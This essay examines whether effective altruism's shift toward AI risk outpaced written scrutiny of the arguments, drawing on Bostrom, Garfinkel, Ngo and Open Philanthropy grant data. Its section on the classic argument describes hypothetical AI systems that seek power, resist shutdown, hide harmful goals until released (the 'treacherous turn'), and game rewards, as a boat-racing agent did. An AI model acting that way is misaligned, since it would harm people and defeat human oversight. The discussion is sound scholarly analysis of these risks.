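# Did effective altruism's turn to AI risk outrun written scrutiny of the arguments?

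## The movement, its institutions and the classic argument for AI risk

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Early on, it put much of its effort into charities that fight disease and poverty. By the middle of the 2010s, some of its most influential members had also come to think that reducing the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence was among the best things anyone could fund or work on. Around 2019 and 2020, several researchers who themselves worked on AI risk complained that the movement had made this shift even though few people had set out the arguments at length and fewer still had publicly looked for flaws in them. To judge that complaint, a reader needs to know something about the movement's ideas, the organizations that acted on them, and the argument that first persuaded many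 of its members.

Most donors start from a cause they already care about, but effective altruists debate which causes should get more money and people than others. They call this cause prioritization. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large funder long known as Open Philanthropy, compares causes on three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help). It uses lead poisoning as an example. Lead contributes to about a million deaths a year, roughly as many as malaria, yet the problem attracted only $10–15 million in annual philanthropy before the funder and its partners set up a fund for it in 2024. In Bangladesh, after the food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had dropped by about 30%.

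Blood samples can show whether removing lead from spices is working, but there is no comparable test for work on AI risk. Coefficient Giving concedes that when a goal is something like reducing the probability of global catastrophe, formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants are less informative, and it relies more on qualitative comparison. The case for such a cause therefore depends far more on argument than the case for removing lead from spices, so the quality of the argument matters more.

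Two further ideas made AI risk look important. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Longtermists usually argue that the future could contain vastly more people than are alive today, so anything that changes its course affects an enormous number of lives. An existential risk, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, threatens human extinction or permanent and drastic damage to the "potential for future desirable development" of intelligent life (quoted in the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014). A future in which people survive but have lost all say over what happens could therefore qualify. For a longtermist, even a small cut in the probability of such an outcome can be worth more than a large and certain benefit now. People can also worry about AI without being longtermists, since a catastrophe in the coming decades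 would kill people who are already alive.

### The organizations and the forums

Open Philanthropy is the most important organization in this history because it had the most money to give. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell 2017). It became independent in June 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Nearly all the decisions at issue predate the renaming, so the older name fits them better.

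80,000 Hours did for careers what Open Philanthropy did for money. It advises people on how to do good through their work and runs a podcast and a job board. In July 2020 the board listed almost 500 vacancies in AI and other fields, such as biosecurity and global poverty. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) summarizes the organization's position that helping to shape the development of AI may be one of the best ways to have a lasting good effect on the long-term future.

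Two research bodies supplied many of the ideas. Bostrom led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), its mission was to study big-picture questions for humanity, including the worst dangers facing it, and its researchers popularized several concepts, including superintelligent AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came to the subject from outside academia, co-founded the other body, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was writing about the dangers of superintelligent machines years before most philosophers or computer scientists took an interest.

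Much of the discussion took place on two websites, LessWrong, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI, and the EA Forum, effective altruism's own discussion site. Anyone can post on either, and readers reply in comments. An argument could become well known and influential in these communities without going through a journal or a publisher, which is one reason it is hard to establish what had been "written" by a given date.

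Holden Karnofsky observed in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2016 that most organizations working to reduce these risks had ties to effective altruism, and that few of the people in them had much experience of mainstream AI research. Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, so he was describing people he knew and might fund.

### The classic argument

The case for AI catastrophe that most effective altruists met first comes from Yudkowsky's essays and from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The book contains the fullest version. Bostrom did not lay it out as a list of premises, though, and readers had to do that for themselves. Philosophical Disquisitions reconstructed the central chapter, whose title asks whether doom is the default outcome, soon after the book appeared, and Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, coded the book's central argument as a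 map of claims and supports. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems will at some point come to exceed human ability in almost every field.
2. One system may pull far ahead of all the others suddenly, and so gain enough power to override any opposition.
3. Intelligence and goals can be combined freely, so a very capable system need not have goals that people would approve of.
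4. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gain power and resources, including resources that people depend on.
5. A system with harmful goals may behave well until it is strong, so good behaviour in tests does not show that it is safe.
6. Existential catastrophe is therefore likely by default, meaning unless people first find a way to give such a system the right goals.

The sudden lead is supposed to come from self-improvement. If a system becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design, each improvement could help it make the next, and it might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. A discontinuity is a sudden, large jump like this in the abilities of a single AI system, as opposed to gradual progress across many. The first system to make the jump could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage and become a "singleton", an agent with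 no serious rivals that can decide by itself what happens to the world.

The orthogonality thesis is meant to counter the hope that great intelligence would bring good values with it. In its best-known formulation, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), it holds that an agent's intelligence, however great or small, places almost no limit in principle on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis depends on Bostrom's use of "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which leaves aside any richer notion of being reasonable or wise. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb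 planner, and so extremely intelligent in Bostrom's sense. By the same reasoning, a machine could be superintelligent while its only final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi.

The thesis concerns only what is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy. It also does not by itself make bad goals probable, though Bostrom separately suggests that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build in than human-like values.

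The instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to explain why even a machine that calculates pi would not be harmless. It holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. A system that calculates pi will calculate more digits if nobody switches it off and if it has more computers. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources a system would use. Suppose its task is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could then use further resources to keep checking the count, since each check makes success very slightly more certain. If using those resources has no downside for the system and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. On this argument, the system could harm people without hating them, because they were in its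 way or because it could use them as raw material.

Here too, the claim in the original paper is more qualified than in many retellings. The reasons for unlimited acquisition are strongest for a singleton that can easily get resources. For an agent among competitors of similar power, acquiring more may not be worth the effort, and Bostrom admits that the strategic considerations there are not well understood. So more of the argument depends on the discontinuity than its single line in the list suggests.

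Bostrom argues that the obvious safeguard, testing a system in a closed environment before release, could fail because a capable system with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well until people released it. He calls the later change in its behaviour the "treacherous turn". To show how experience could mislead careful people, he tells a story in which automated vehicles and weapons grow smarter over some decades and cause fewer accidents. Everyone concludes, on good evidence, that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general system, find that its behaviour improves as its intelligence rises, and release it, after which the trend reverses.

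Strategic concealment is only one way for this to happen. Imagine a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While its abilities are limited, it can reach the goal only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is more capable, it may find that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain work better. The goal was the same throughout, and the good behaviour was perfectly genuine while it lasted. (Philosophical Disquisitions pointed out an awkward consequence at once: if treacherous turns are possible, no amount of reassuring evidence could ever rule one out.)

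The example also illustrates misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Small cases already exist. *Artificial Intelligence*, an academic survey of these arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a program that developers trained to win a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. It steered the boat in circles, collecting points indefinitely, and did not finish the race. The classic argument concerns the same kind of failure in a system that nobody can correct.

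The strength of the conclusion varies between versions of the argument. The reconstruction in Philosophical Disquisitions concludes that the first superintelligence *could* have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction. In Betz's map, catastrophe is a "plausible" default outcome of an intelligence explosion, and the explosion itself is only a serious possibility. Many people drew the stronger conclusion that we should expect catastrophe unless someone prevents it. Showing that something will probably happen takes much more support than showing that it could, and someone deciding on a career needs to know which is being claimed.

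### The newer arguments

From about 2018, other arguments for AI risk that drop or change premises of the classic argument became prominent, at first mostly in blog posts. The AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept misalignment but dropped the premise that progress would be discontinuous. On their view, things may go badly even if progress is gradual and spread across many systems, because people come to rely throughout the economy on AI systems whose goals are not quite right, until human values have little influence on what happens. Their argument depends on a gap between AI systems in general and humans, whereas the classic argument depends on a gap between the leading system and its nearest rival. Bales and colleagues describe two ways AI systems could gain power that are consistent with this view. Software is easy to copy, so capable systems could become very numerous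 and act together, and people might hand over power willingly because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones. Other writers left out misalignment and pointed to deliberate misuse, a greater chance of war between major powers, or competition that slowly erodes the things people value. For several of these arguments, it is less clear that the result would be an *existential* catastrophe, and a person could find one of them convincing while rejecting the classic argument altogether.

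### Open Philanthropy's decision in 2016

Open Philanthropy's interest in AI was exploratory at first. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* warned that it was a "shallow overview" of a topic new to its staff. In May 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) announced that AI would be a major priority that year. It focused on "transformative AI", roughly AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a companion post defending the decision, Karnofsky put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called the decision a "bet", chiefly of senior staff time, that he thought was worth the risk.

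His case differed in part from the classic argument. He worried about misuse as well as accidents, and he thought rapid, unexpected progress could make the risks worse, without treating such progress as a premise. His impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, though perhaps likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. He acknowledged a danger that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber" with its closest advisers and the effective altruism community, and said he had not been able to share publicly everything important behind his estimate of when transformative AI might arrive.

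Karnofsky's team asked 35 AI researchers outside its existing circle for a conversation, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. Strong scepticism was less common than the team had expected, and most of those with a view seemed broadly supportive. But most had not spent much time on the questions, so their support is weak evidence that the argument is sound. A few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were confidential, so outsiders could not check what anyone had said.

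That September, Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* how he had moved from sceptic to advocate. He had once assumed that the relevant experts had good reasons not to worry and weren't bothering to give them. He now believed that no established field had the relevant expertise. He had also grown more open to simple, logical arguments that have no clear flaws but reach strange conclusions, and he thought they generally deserve serious attention "until and unless flaws are uncovered".

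## What the complaint says, premise by premise

Karnofsky had come to think that a simple argument deserves serious attention until somebody finds a flaw in it. That rule is only safe if people are looking for flaws. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists at a conference in London, Ben Garfinkel (2018) argued that hardly anyone was. He was himself an AI governance researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute.

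He discussed three ways AI might do lasting harm. It might make wars between great powers more likely, decisions about its design or governance might lock in something bad for a very long time, or an advanced system might cause a catastrophic accident. He thought the danger of war was plausible, but hardly anyone had studied whether AI would be destabilizing. He found the case for lock-in harder to make, because there are few historical examples of people foreseeably fixing something in place for centuries. He had more to say about accidents, the subject of the classic argument. The writing on them was mostly *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, plus a handful of shorter pieces with similar concerns. Most of it predated the rise of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that now dominates AI research. Very few sceptical experts had written out, point by point,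 where they thought the arguments went wrong.

Garfinkel also questioned the simpler argument that because AI will change the world enormously, working on it must be a good way to shape the future. An Englishman in 1780 might have foreseen that industry would transform the world and still not have known how to do anything that would predictably help people today. To have leverage over the future, a longtermist needs to work on something that could go either way and whose result will last.

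Garfinkel went further in his interview with 80,000 Hours. It was published in July 2020, but he said in an EA Forum Q&A that he had recorded it about a year earlier, so it mostly describes the writing as of 2019. He said that many of the newer arguments came down to "a couple of blog posts written in the past year". If the whole case for treating AI as an existential risk depended on those, he said, he would not feel comfortable advocating that millions of dollars go into the field or that large numbers of people change careers, which seemed to be happening. He mostly disagreed with the rigorously worked-out arguments, and nobody had fleshed out the ones he found more sympathetic.

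Garfinkel gave the example of an exchange between Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano had written a post about how AI could go badly. Hanson replied that it described a familiar problem in economics, in which someone delegates a task to an agent with slightly different interests, such as a mechanic who recommends unnecessary repairs. He said that nothing in the economic literature suggests the problem gets worse when the agent is smarter. Christiano answered, and the exchange fizzled out. Garfinkel thought that a ten-minute post and a five-minute criticism of it weren't enough if people meant to use the argument as their main reason for treating misalignment as an existential risk, and he didn't think it would take much to do better. After the recording, two researchers, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, looked into the economics. They concluded that its models rarely deal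 with agents more intelligent than the people they work for, so its findings don't transfer easily to AI. Garfinkel was largely persuaded.

Richard Ngo, who worked on AI safety, noticed a different symptom. At a conference in early 2019, the variety of reasons that attendees gave for considering AI safety important surprised him. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, counted at least six arguments, distinct in the sense that a person could believe any one of them and none of the others. Among them were the classic argument, Christiano's scenario of a gradual loss of control, and the danger that people would misuse AI or use it carelessly. The other three ran roughly as follows:

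- Even if people knew exactly what they wanted from a superintelligent system, they would not know how to make one that tries to do it.
- No person or committee is safe enough to hold the power that AI might give them over very long periods.
- AI will have such large effects that it must be worth finding out how to steer them.

Ngo thought the quality of the arguments for a conclusion mattered much more than their number, and he took their variety as weak evidence against their quality. If a field's conclusions stay the same while its reasons change, its members may be looking for support for something they already believe. Garfinkel had given the same warning in his talk, calling the pattern "justification drift". He had admitted to some of it himself, since his main worry had moved from accidents toward war.

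Ngo also offered a good defence, which he credited to Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have feared deliberate use, accidental use, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability. An anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have looked just as scattered, and it would still have been right to worry. By this analogy, a community can reasonably have many different reasons for concern, but it still needs to explain them fully. Ngo himself concluded that AI safety researchers were "still confused about the very problem we are facing" and needed to clarify and debate their core ideas in public writing.

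Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, compared the detailed case in *Superintelligence* with the arguments that had since become prominent. Tom Adamczewski wrote the piece in February 2019, while at the Future of Humanity Institute, and published it that May. He found that the later arguments were generally less detailed, and that it was often unclear which of them actually motivated people. That matters because the same evidence should move different people differently. Someone who prioritizes AI because a discontinuity seems probable should reconsider if progress turns out to be gradual, but someone with other reasons need not. A person who sees no other way of affecting the far future might stick with AI even if a discontinuity were unlikely. (A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that he had left out what may be a common position, that a discontinuity is improbable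 but still likely enough to be worth preparing for.)

These three complaints are not independent. Adamczewski credited many of his ideas to Garfinkel and thanked Ngo for help with drafts, and Ngo's post cites Garfinkel's talk. They also made somewhat different points. Ngo did not discuss funding. Adamczewski wanted people to clarify their reasons partly so that others could judge how strong the case for prioritizing AI was. Only Garfinkel said outright that the arguments were not good enough to support some of the advice people were giving.

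### The argument in five premises

Garfinkel made most of his case aloud, which is a little awkward for a complaint about missing text. One listener responded with 80 minutes of video, and in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* remarked that an interview suits the critical analysis of texts less well than an article does. Written out as an argument, the complaint is tidier than anything Garfinkel, Ngo or Adamczewski produced:

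1. Much money and many careers were moving to AI risk.
2. The arguments that somebody had worked out at length have serious gaps.
3. The newer arguments existed only in short posts.
4. Few people had criticised either the classic argument or the newer ones in detail.
5. Urging people to switch into a field requires better-examined arguments than that.

So the advice outran the scrutiny.

The complaint depends on both the second and third premises. If the classic argument were sound, it would hardly matter that the newer arguments were short. And if someone had set out one of the newer arguments in full and it had held up, people could have given up the classic argument without much loss.

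An argument with a "serious gap" can still have a true conclusion. Garfinkel compared his position to that of someone reading a published mathematical proof who finds an assumption that looks wrong and a step he can't fill in. The theorem may be true and the proof repairable, but nobody should treat the matter as settled until somebody repairs it. He added on one of his slides that if people had failed until recently to notice important problems with the classic arguments, they should also doubt their ability to assess the new ones. The shortage of critics therefore matters even to someone who finds the newer arguments convincing.

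The premise about switching is narrow. Garfinkel thought that a machine learning researcher who cared about the long-term future would probably do well to take up alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But he would have been uncomfortable telling someone who was leaning toward work on biological risks to drop it for AI. He worried that effective altruists sometimes gave the impression that AI was so much more important than anything else that even this person should switch.

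Garfinkel remembered that impression as stronger a few years before 2020. He recalled that many longtermists felt AI risk was by far the most urgent problem, and that some wondered whether to encourage people to start a doctorate in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they finished. He said he might be exaggerating. One reader replied that the description mostly did not match their experience, while the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that his own was closer to Garfinkel's. It is hard to know from so few recollections how widespread the feeling was.

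Garfinkel also thought that by 2020 the classic arguments had lost much of their influence on safety researchers. They mattered more outside that core group, where they still affected which causes people prioritized and which careers they chose. His complaint is therefore mainly about those choices. Safety researchers could be doing excellent work on a problem even if other people had exaggerated it.

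### What Garfinkel was not claiming

Garfinkel did not think the risk from AI was negligible, but he thought it was much smaller than he once had. In the interview he said that his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from accidents had fallen by roughly a factor of ten, though he warned that he didn't really know how to put a number on it. He had become more concerned about other ways AI could matter in the long run, but not enough to make up the difference. His remaining worry about accidents rested on a very general argument: AI systems already fail in small ways, future systems will probably be far more powerful, and the danger may grow with their power.

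In 2020, a reader of the Forum thread asked Garfinkel for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, and he answered 0.1 to 1 percent. He considered this "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern". It was low for the field, and a reader who kept a database of such estimates had found only one lower. Another reader combined the figure with the tenfold fall and inferred that he must have started at between 1 and 10 percent, which he thought sounded reasonable. But the fall concerns accidents, while the 2020 figure covers any catastrophe that AI causes. Both are also rough personal judgements, and too much arithmetic makes them look more precise than they are.

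He also thought society obviously spent too little on AI safety, less than the cost of making and marketing a single animated film. In 2018 he guessed that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on technical safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. He supported the field's continued growth, and in the talk he placed AI "head and shoulders above most areas" that someone might choose.

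That praise is consistent with Garfinkel's reluctance to urge people to switch, because "most areas" is a low bar for an effective altruist. His doubts were about how AI compared with the best alternatives, such as preventing pandemics or nuclear war. Someone can think a field deserves far more people and still not want to take them from those causes.

He did not accuse anyone of suppressing dissent. 80,000 Hours, which had heavily promoted careers in AI, published more than two and a half hours of conversation with him, much of it about his objections. By his account, people cited his talk as evidence that effective altruists were critical enough. He thought would-be critics had mostly held back because they doubted their own expertise or assumed someone else had already dealt with the problem.

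Some flaws are also hard to put into words. Zeno's argument that motion is impossible has only a few steps and an obviously false conclusion, yet by Garfinkel's account nobody could say clearly what was wrong with it until around 1900. Flaws in an argument about "intelligence" and "goals", with more steps and a conclusion that might be true, could go unnoticed for a long time even if nobody silenced its critics. Garfinkel's own good reception is weak evidence that critics weren't silenced, since a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute could expect a better hearing than an outsider. When someone in the Forum thread asked whether the problem was too much deference or that nobody had examined the arguments properly, he replied that something had gone wrong but he wasn't entirely sure what.

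### The comparison with climate change

In the interview, Garfinkel asked listeners to suppose that the argument that climate change is real depended on a couple of blog posts, some conversations among generalists, or one book that many people had since moved away from. He said they would not find that satisfactory and should probably feel the same way about AI.

The comparison is an unfair measure of how badly effective altruists had failed. Scientists can measure the climate as it changes, but nobody could observe a catastrophe caused by machines that did not yet exist, and a new concern will have a smaller literature than an established one. Garfinkel was also comparing a claim about what is happening, that the climate is changing, with a claim about how bad things could get, that AI poses an existential risk. A closer counterpart to the AI claim would be that warming could end civilization,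 which a temperature record cannot establish by itself.

Garfinkel had drawn a related contrast in his 2018 talk. Nuclear war has nearly happened, so we can set a rough minimum on the chance that work to prevent it is useful, and he thought much the same was true of pandemics. He found it difficult to set such a minimum with confidence for AI.

The comparison works much better for the missing work that needed no observations. People could have written out an argument's assumptions, checked Christiano's scenario against the economics of delegation, or replied to *Superintelligence* in detail without waiting for advanced AI. The lack of data arguably makes this kind of work more important, because careful reading is one of the few other ways to correct mistakes.

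### Which premise each reply attacks

Garfinkel's own figures give some reason to doubt that effective altruism had shifted much toward AI risk. In 2018 he put AI at only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants, and he noted that most effective altruists who answered surveys did not rank it as the top priority. He was more struck by the momentum toward AI, especially in careers.

One reader of the Forum thread gave a different answer to the claim that the classic argument has serious gaps. The reader granted that the argument goes wrong, but only by taking a reasonable idea too literally. In the reader's view, sufficiently capable AI may well bring very fast progress, and the mistake is to assume that the progress must come suddenly and in one particular system. Garfinkel agreed that there was some merit in the underlying intuition that systems more powerful than people would be dangerous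 if their goals differed from ours, and that such differences might be hard to rule out. But he was not sure that anyone could turn it into a rigorous argument that works.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, disputed the premise that criticism was scarce, pointing to his own posts and saying that others had noticed problems too. Garfinkel agreed that some good critiques were more than a decade old. Other people accepted the premise. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, a sympathetic response to the talk, said "We have no good critics" and called for a clearer written case. Its writer also claimed to have a very good "internal map" of the arguments and the usual objections, which may be excellent but which nobody else can check.

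The first of two main replies to the complaint is that much of the important reasoning existed in private documents and conversations. People who give this reply reject the premises that the newer arguments existed only in short posts and that few people had criticised the arguments in detail. Garfinkel allowed for this possibility in 2018, when he said that many more arguments were unpublished and that he could not judge how compelling they were. The second reply is that people were right to defer to researchers they trusted. Someone who gives this reply can accept everything Garfinkel said about the published record. They reject the premise about what it takes to justify urging someone to switch, because a person may reasonably act on an argument they have not examined if someone reliable has examined it. People who think AI risk was worth the bet anyway, because the stakes were high and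 the field was small, reject the same premise.

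## How far money and careers had moved

The records from 2015 to 2021 support the complaint's starting claim that much money and many careers were moving to AI risk, although Garfinkel's own 5% figure gives some reason to doubt it. The money and the number of people both grew several times over. But the records don't show that AI had taken over effective altruism, since most of the money was still going elsewhere. AI was more prominent among the movement's most committed members than in its donations, and more prominent still in what its leaders wanted for the future.

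Four measures bear on this, and each misses something:

- Dollars granted. Funders publish and date their grants, but they often award several years' money on one day, sometimes to an organization that does much else besides.
- Share of all effective altruist giving. This sets AI against other causes, but somebody has to decide which donors count as effective altruists.
- People working full time. This comes closest to careers. It is hard to know what to do with people who split their time, or who do relevant work and call it something else.
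- Stated priorities in surveys. These show where people would like the movement to go. Stating a preference costs nothing, though, and small changes of wording can change the answer.

### Open Philanthropy's grants, year by year

In 2015, Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to a call for research proposals by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wanted AI to be "robust and beneficial" (Open Philanthropy, 2017). By October 2016, Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to AI risk, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most of that was a $5.5 million grant to help launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

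The sums jumped in 2017. Open Philanthropy gave the AI laboratory OpenAI $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years (*OpenAI — General Support*, 2017). It had given MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 because it had strong reservations about the group's research agenda, but in 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). It also gave Bostrom's institute just under $2 million (*Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017).

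Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, took the 2019 and 2020 totals from Open Philanthropy's grants database and reported them in *An analysis of Metaculus predictions of future EA resources* (2021). The 2021 figure, $64.1 million, is the resolution of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021).

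We can estimate by subtraction that the figure for 2018 was at most about $21 million. In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), Benjamin Todd put AI funding from all effective altruist donors at about $40 million a year, largely by averaging Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019. That rate gives $120 million over three years, from which we subtract the three 2017 grants above and Dillon's $63 million for 2019.

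| Year | Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants | Share of its total |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | at least $1.2 million | – |
| 2016 | about $6 million by early October | – |
| 2017 | at least $36 million | 7–12% (2017 and 2018 together) |
| 2018 | probably $21 million or less | 7–12% (2017 and 2018 together) |
| 2019 | $63 million | 21% |
| 2020 | $15 million | 6% |
| 2021 | $64 million | – |

The range for 2017 and 2018 is also calculated from other figures. Todd's average for all of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019 was about $260 million a year. Subtracting Dillon's 2019 total of $298 million from the three-year total should leave roughly $480 million for 2017 and 2018 together. These numbers are rough, because Todd made some small adjustments of his own and the funder kept adding old grants to its database.

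The table shows growth, but one large grant, to OpenAI, accounts for over four fifths of the known money in 2017. If we count it all in the year it was awarded, AI funding rises to about six times its 2016 level and then falls. If we spread it over the three years it was meant to cover, the known grants for 2017 come to about $16 million, and funding may not have fallen in 2018. The other two grants in 2017 total less than $6 million, which is no more than in 2016.

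The drop in 2020, from $63 million to $15 million, probably has a similar explanation. In its review of 2019, Open Philanthropy described a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, as that year's largest recommendation. It had already counted the grant in its review of 2018, but its database lists the grant under 2019, and the money paid for work that continued well after both years. It would be a mistake to conclude from the drop that Open Philanthropy was losing interest in AI.

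Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, identified 107 grants and found that their inflation-adjusted yearly total rose by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021. The result is weak because it rests on only seven uneven yearly totals. The p-value is 0.11, which means that if there were no underlying trend, chance alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero about one time in nine. Grilo described this as 90% confidence that the amount had grown, but a p-value doesn't give the probability that a trend exists. He found no real trend in the size of individual grants. His trend line implies an average of about $31 million a year in 2020 dollars, or roughly $215 million over the seven years, which is close to the table's total.

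Garfinkel's 5% looks roughly right, though it may be a little low. On the rough figures above, at least 7% of Open Philanthropy's dollars in 2017 and 2018 went to AI. He spoke of 5% "of the grants", so he may have been counting grants rather than dollars, or using a longer period. The share of dollars rose to 21% in 2019, the year after his talk, and fell to about 6% in 2020. For the two years combined, it was 14%.

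### What counts as AI risk work

The figures so far rely on Open Philanthropy's labels, which differ between its website and its downloadable database. When Grilo downloaded the database as a spreadsheet, only three grants carried the AI label, against the 107 he found on the website. The same problem arose with Tyler Maule's *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a tally of public grants from several funders. One reader concluded from the downloaded file that in 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a new donor, had already given ten times as much to AI as Open Philanthropy. Maule replied that the download kept only one label for each grant. One AI grant of more than $13 million, from March 2022, appeared there only under "Longtermism".

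Even a correctly labelled grant can give a wrong idea of how much safety research it funded. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was general support for the whole organization, so it would be odd to count it all as safety research. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Seb Farquhar's survey of spending, estimates that OpenAI probably had the equivalent of between half and one and a half people working full time on safety at the end of 2016, a few months before the award. Open Philanthropy presented the grant as the start of a partnership, though, and influence over a leading lab could be very valuable to people worried about AI.

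Farquhar tried to avoid this by counting money when somebody spent it on the work. He included organizations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and counted an estimated fraction for those that did so only part of the time. He left out near-term AI policy work and mainstream computer science that might turn out to be useful, such as work on verification. For companies, he guessed how much time individual researchers gave to safety and counted that time at a rate of $300,000 a year per researcher.

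His totals are much smaller than the grant figures:

- 2014: $1.75 million, almost all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute
- 2015: $3.3 million
- 2016: $6.6 million, across more than 50 organizations
- 2017: $10.5 million, which was a forecast

MIRI was still the largest technical group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four people. The amount of work may have grown even less than the modest rise in spending suggests, because several key researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to companies that paid them far more. By Farquhar's figures, a lightly funded researcher who joined OpenAI could cost about ten times as much for the same work.

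Still, spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. Growth that fast can count as "much money" moving into the field, even if the total is tiny by most standards.

### The *Boss Baby* comparison

Garfinkel said that making and marketing the animated film *The Boss Baby* (2017) had cost more than all the long-term AI safety and governance research ever done. The film's reported production budget was about $125 million, and marketing would have added a good deal to that.

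Farquhar's figures for 2014 to 2017 add up to about $22 million. The field before then was mostly two small institutes, and ten earlier years at their 2014 rate, which is surely too many years, would add $17.5 million. This estimate assumes that spending then doubled to $21 million in 2018 and again to $42 million in 2019, although Farquhar forecast growth of only 60% for 2017. Half of the 2019 spending counts, because Garfinkel recorded the interview around the middle of that year. The total is about $82 million, so Garfinkel was right even without counting the marketing.

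The comparison holds for research already done, but the two amounts are closer if we count money promised. By the figures in the table, Open Philanthropy's AI grants up to the end of 2019 total as much as $127 million, about what the film cost to make. But the OpenAI and CSET grants were for several years of work, most of it still to come when CSET's grant began, and a good part of the OpenAI money presumably went to things other than safety.

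But the comparison is with what society spends on entertainment. Whether effective altruists were putting too much of their own money into AI depends on what else they could have funded.

### AI's share of money and people

Todd's article is the best attempt to compare AI with the rest of the movement's work. He made most of his estimates for 2019 in early 2020 and adjusted a few when he wrote the article. He asked readers to treat them all as extremely rough. The table below gives his estimates for the main causes and the division of resources that people at a 2020 meeting of effective altruist leaders said would be ideal.

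| Cause | Share of money, 2019 | Share of highly engaged people, 2019 | Leaders' ideal share of resources, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | 44% | 6% | 9% |
| Farm animals | 13% | 10% | 8% |
| AI risk | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 4% | 9% |
| Movement building, rationality and cause prioritization | 6% | 37% | 23% |

AI received about $40 million out of $416 million. Todd concluded from this that it wasn't fair to describe effective altruism as dominated by AI. That seems right for money, since global health received more than four times as much as AI.

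The 10% figure depends on which donors are counted. Todd left out those who didn't give explicitly as effective altruists, including the Gates Foundation, because otherwise he might have had to add billions of dollars for global health, pandemics and climate change, which would have made AI's share negligible. Maule used different criteria and left out about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's grants, in areas such as criminal justice reform. He counted $2.6 billion in grants between 2012 and 2022, with 63% going to global health. His choice makes little difference to AI's share. Removing near-term US policy, the category that includes criminal justice, from Todd's total raises it by less than a percentage point.

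The figures for people come from the 2019 EA Survey, a questionnaire for members of the movement, and cover those who rated their own engagement at five out of five. AI was the largest single category, since the 37% in the table combines three categories. Respondents could name several problem areas, and Todd scaled the answers to add up to 100%. If many respondents named more than one area, the share who did at least some work on AI was higher than 18%.

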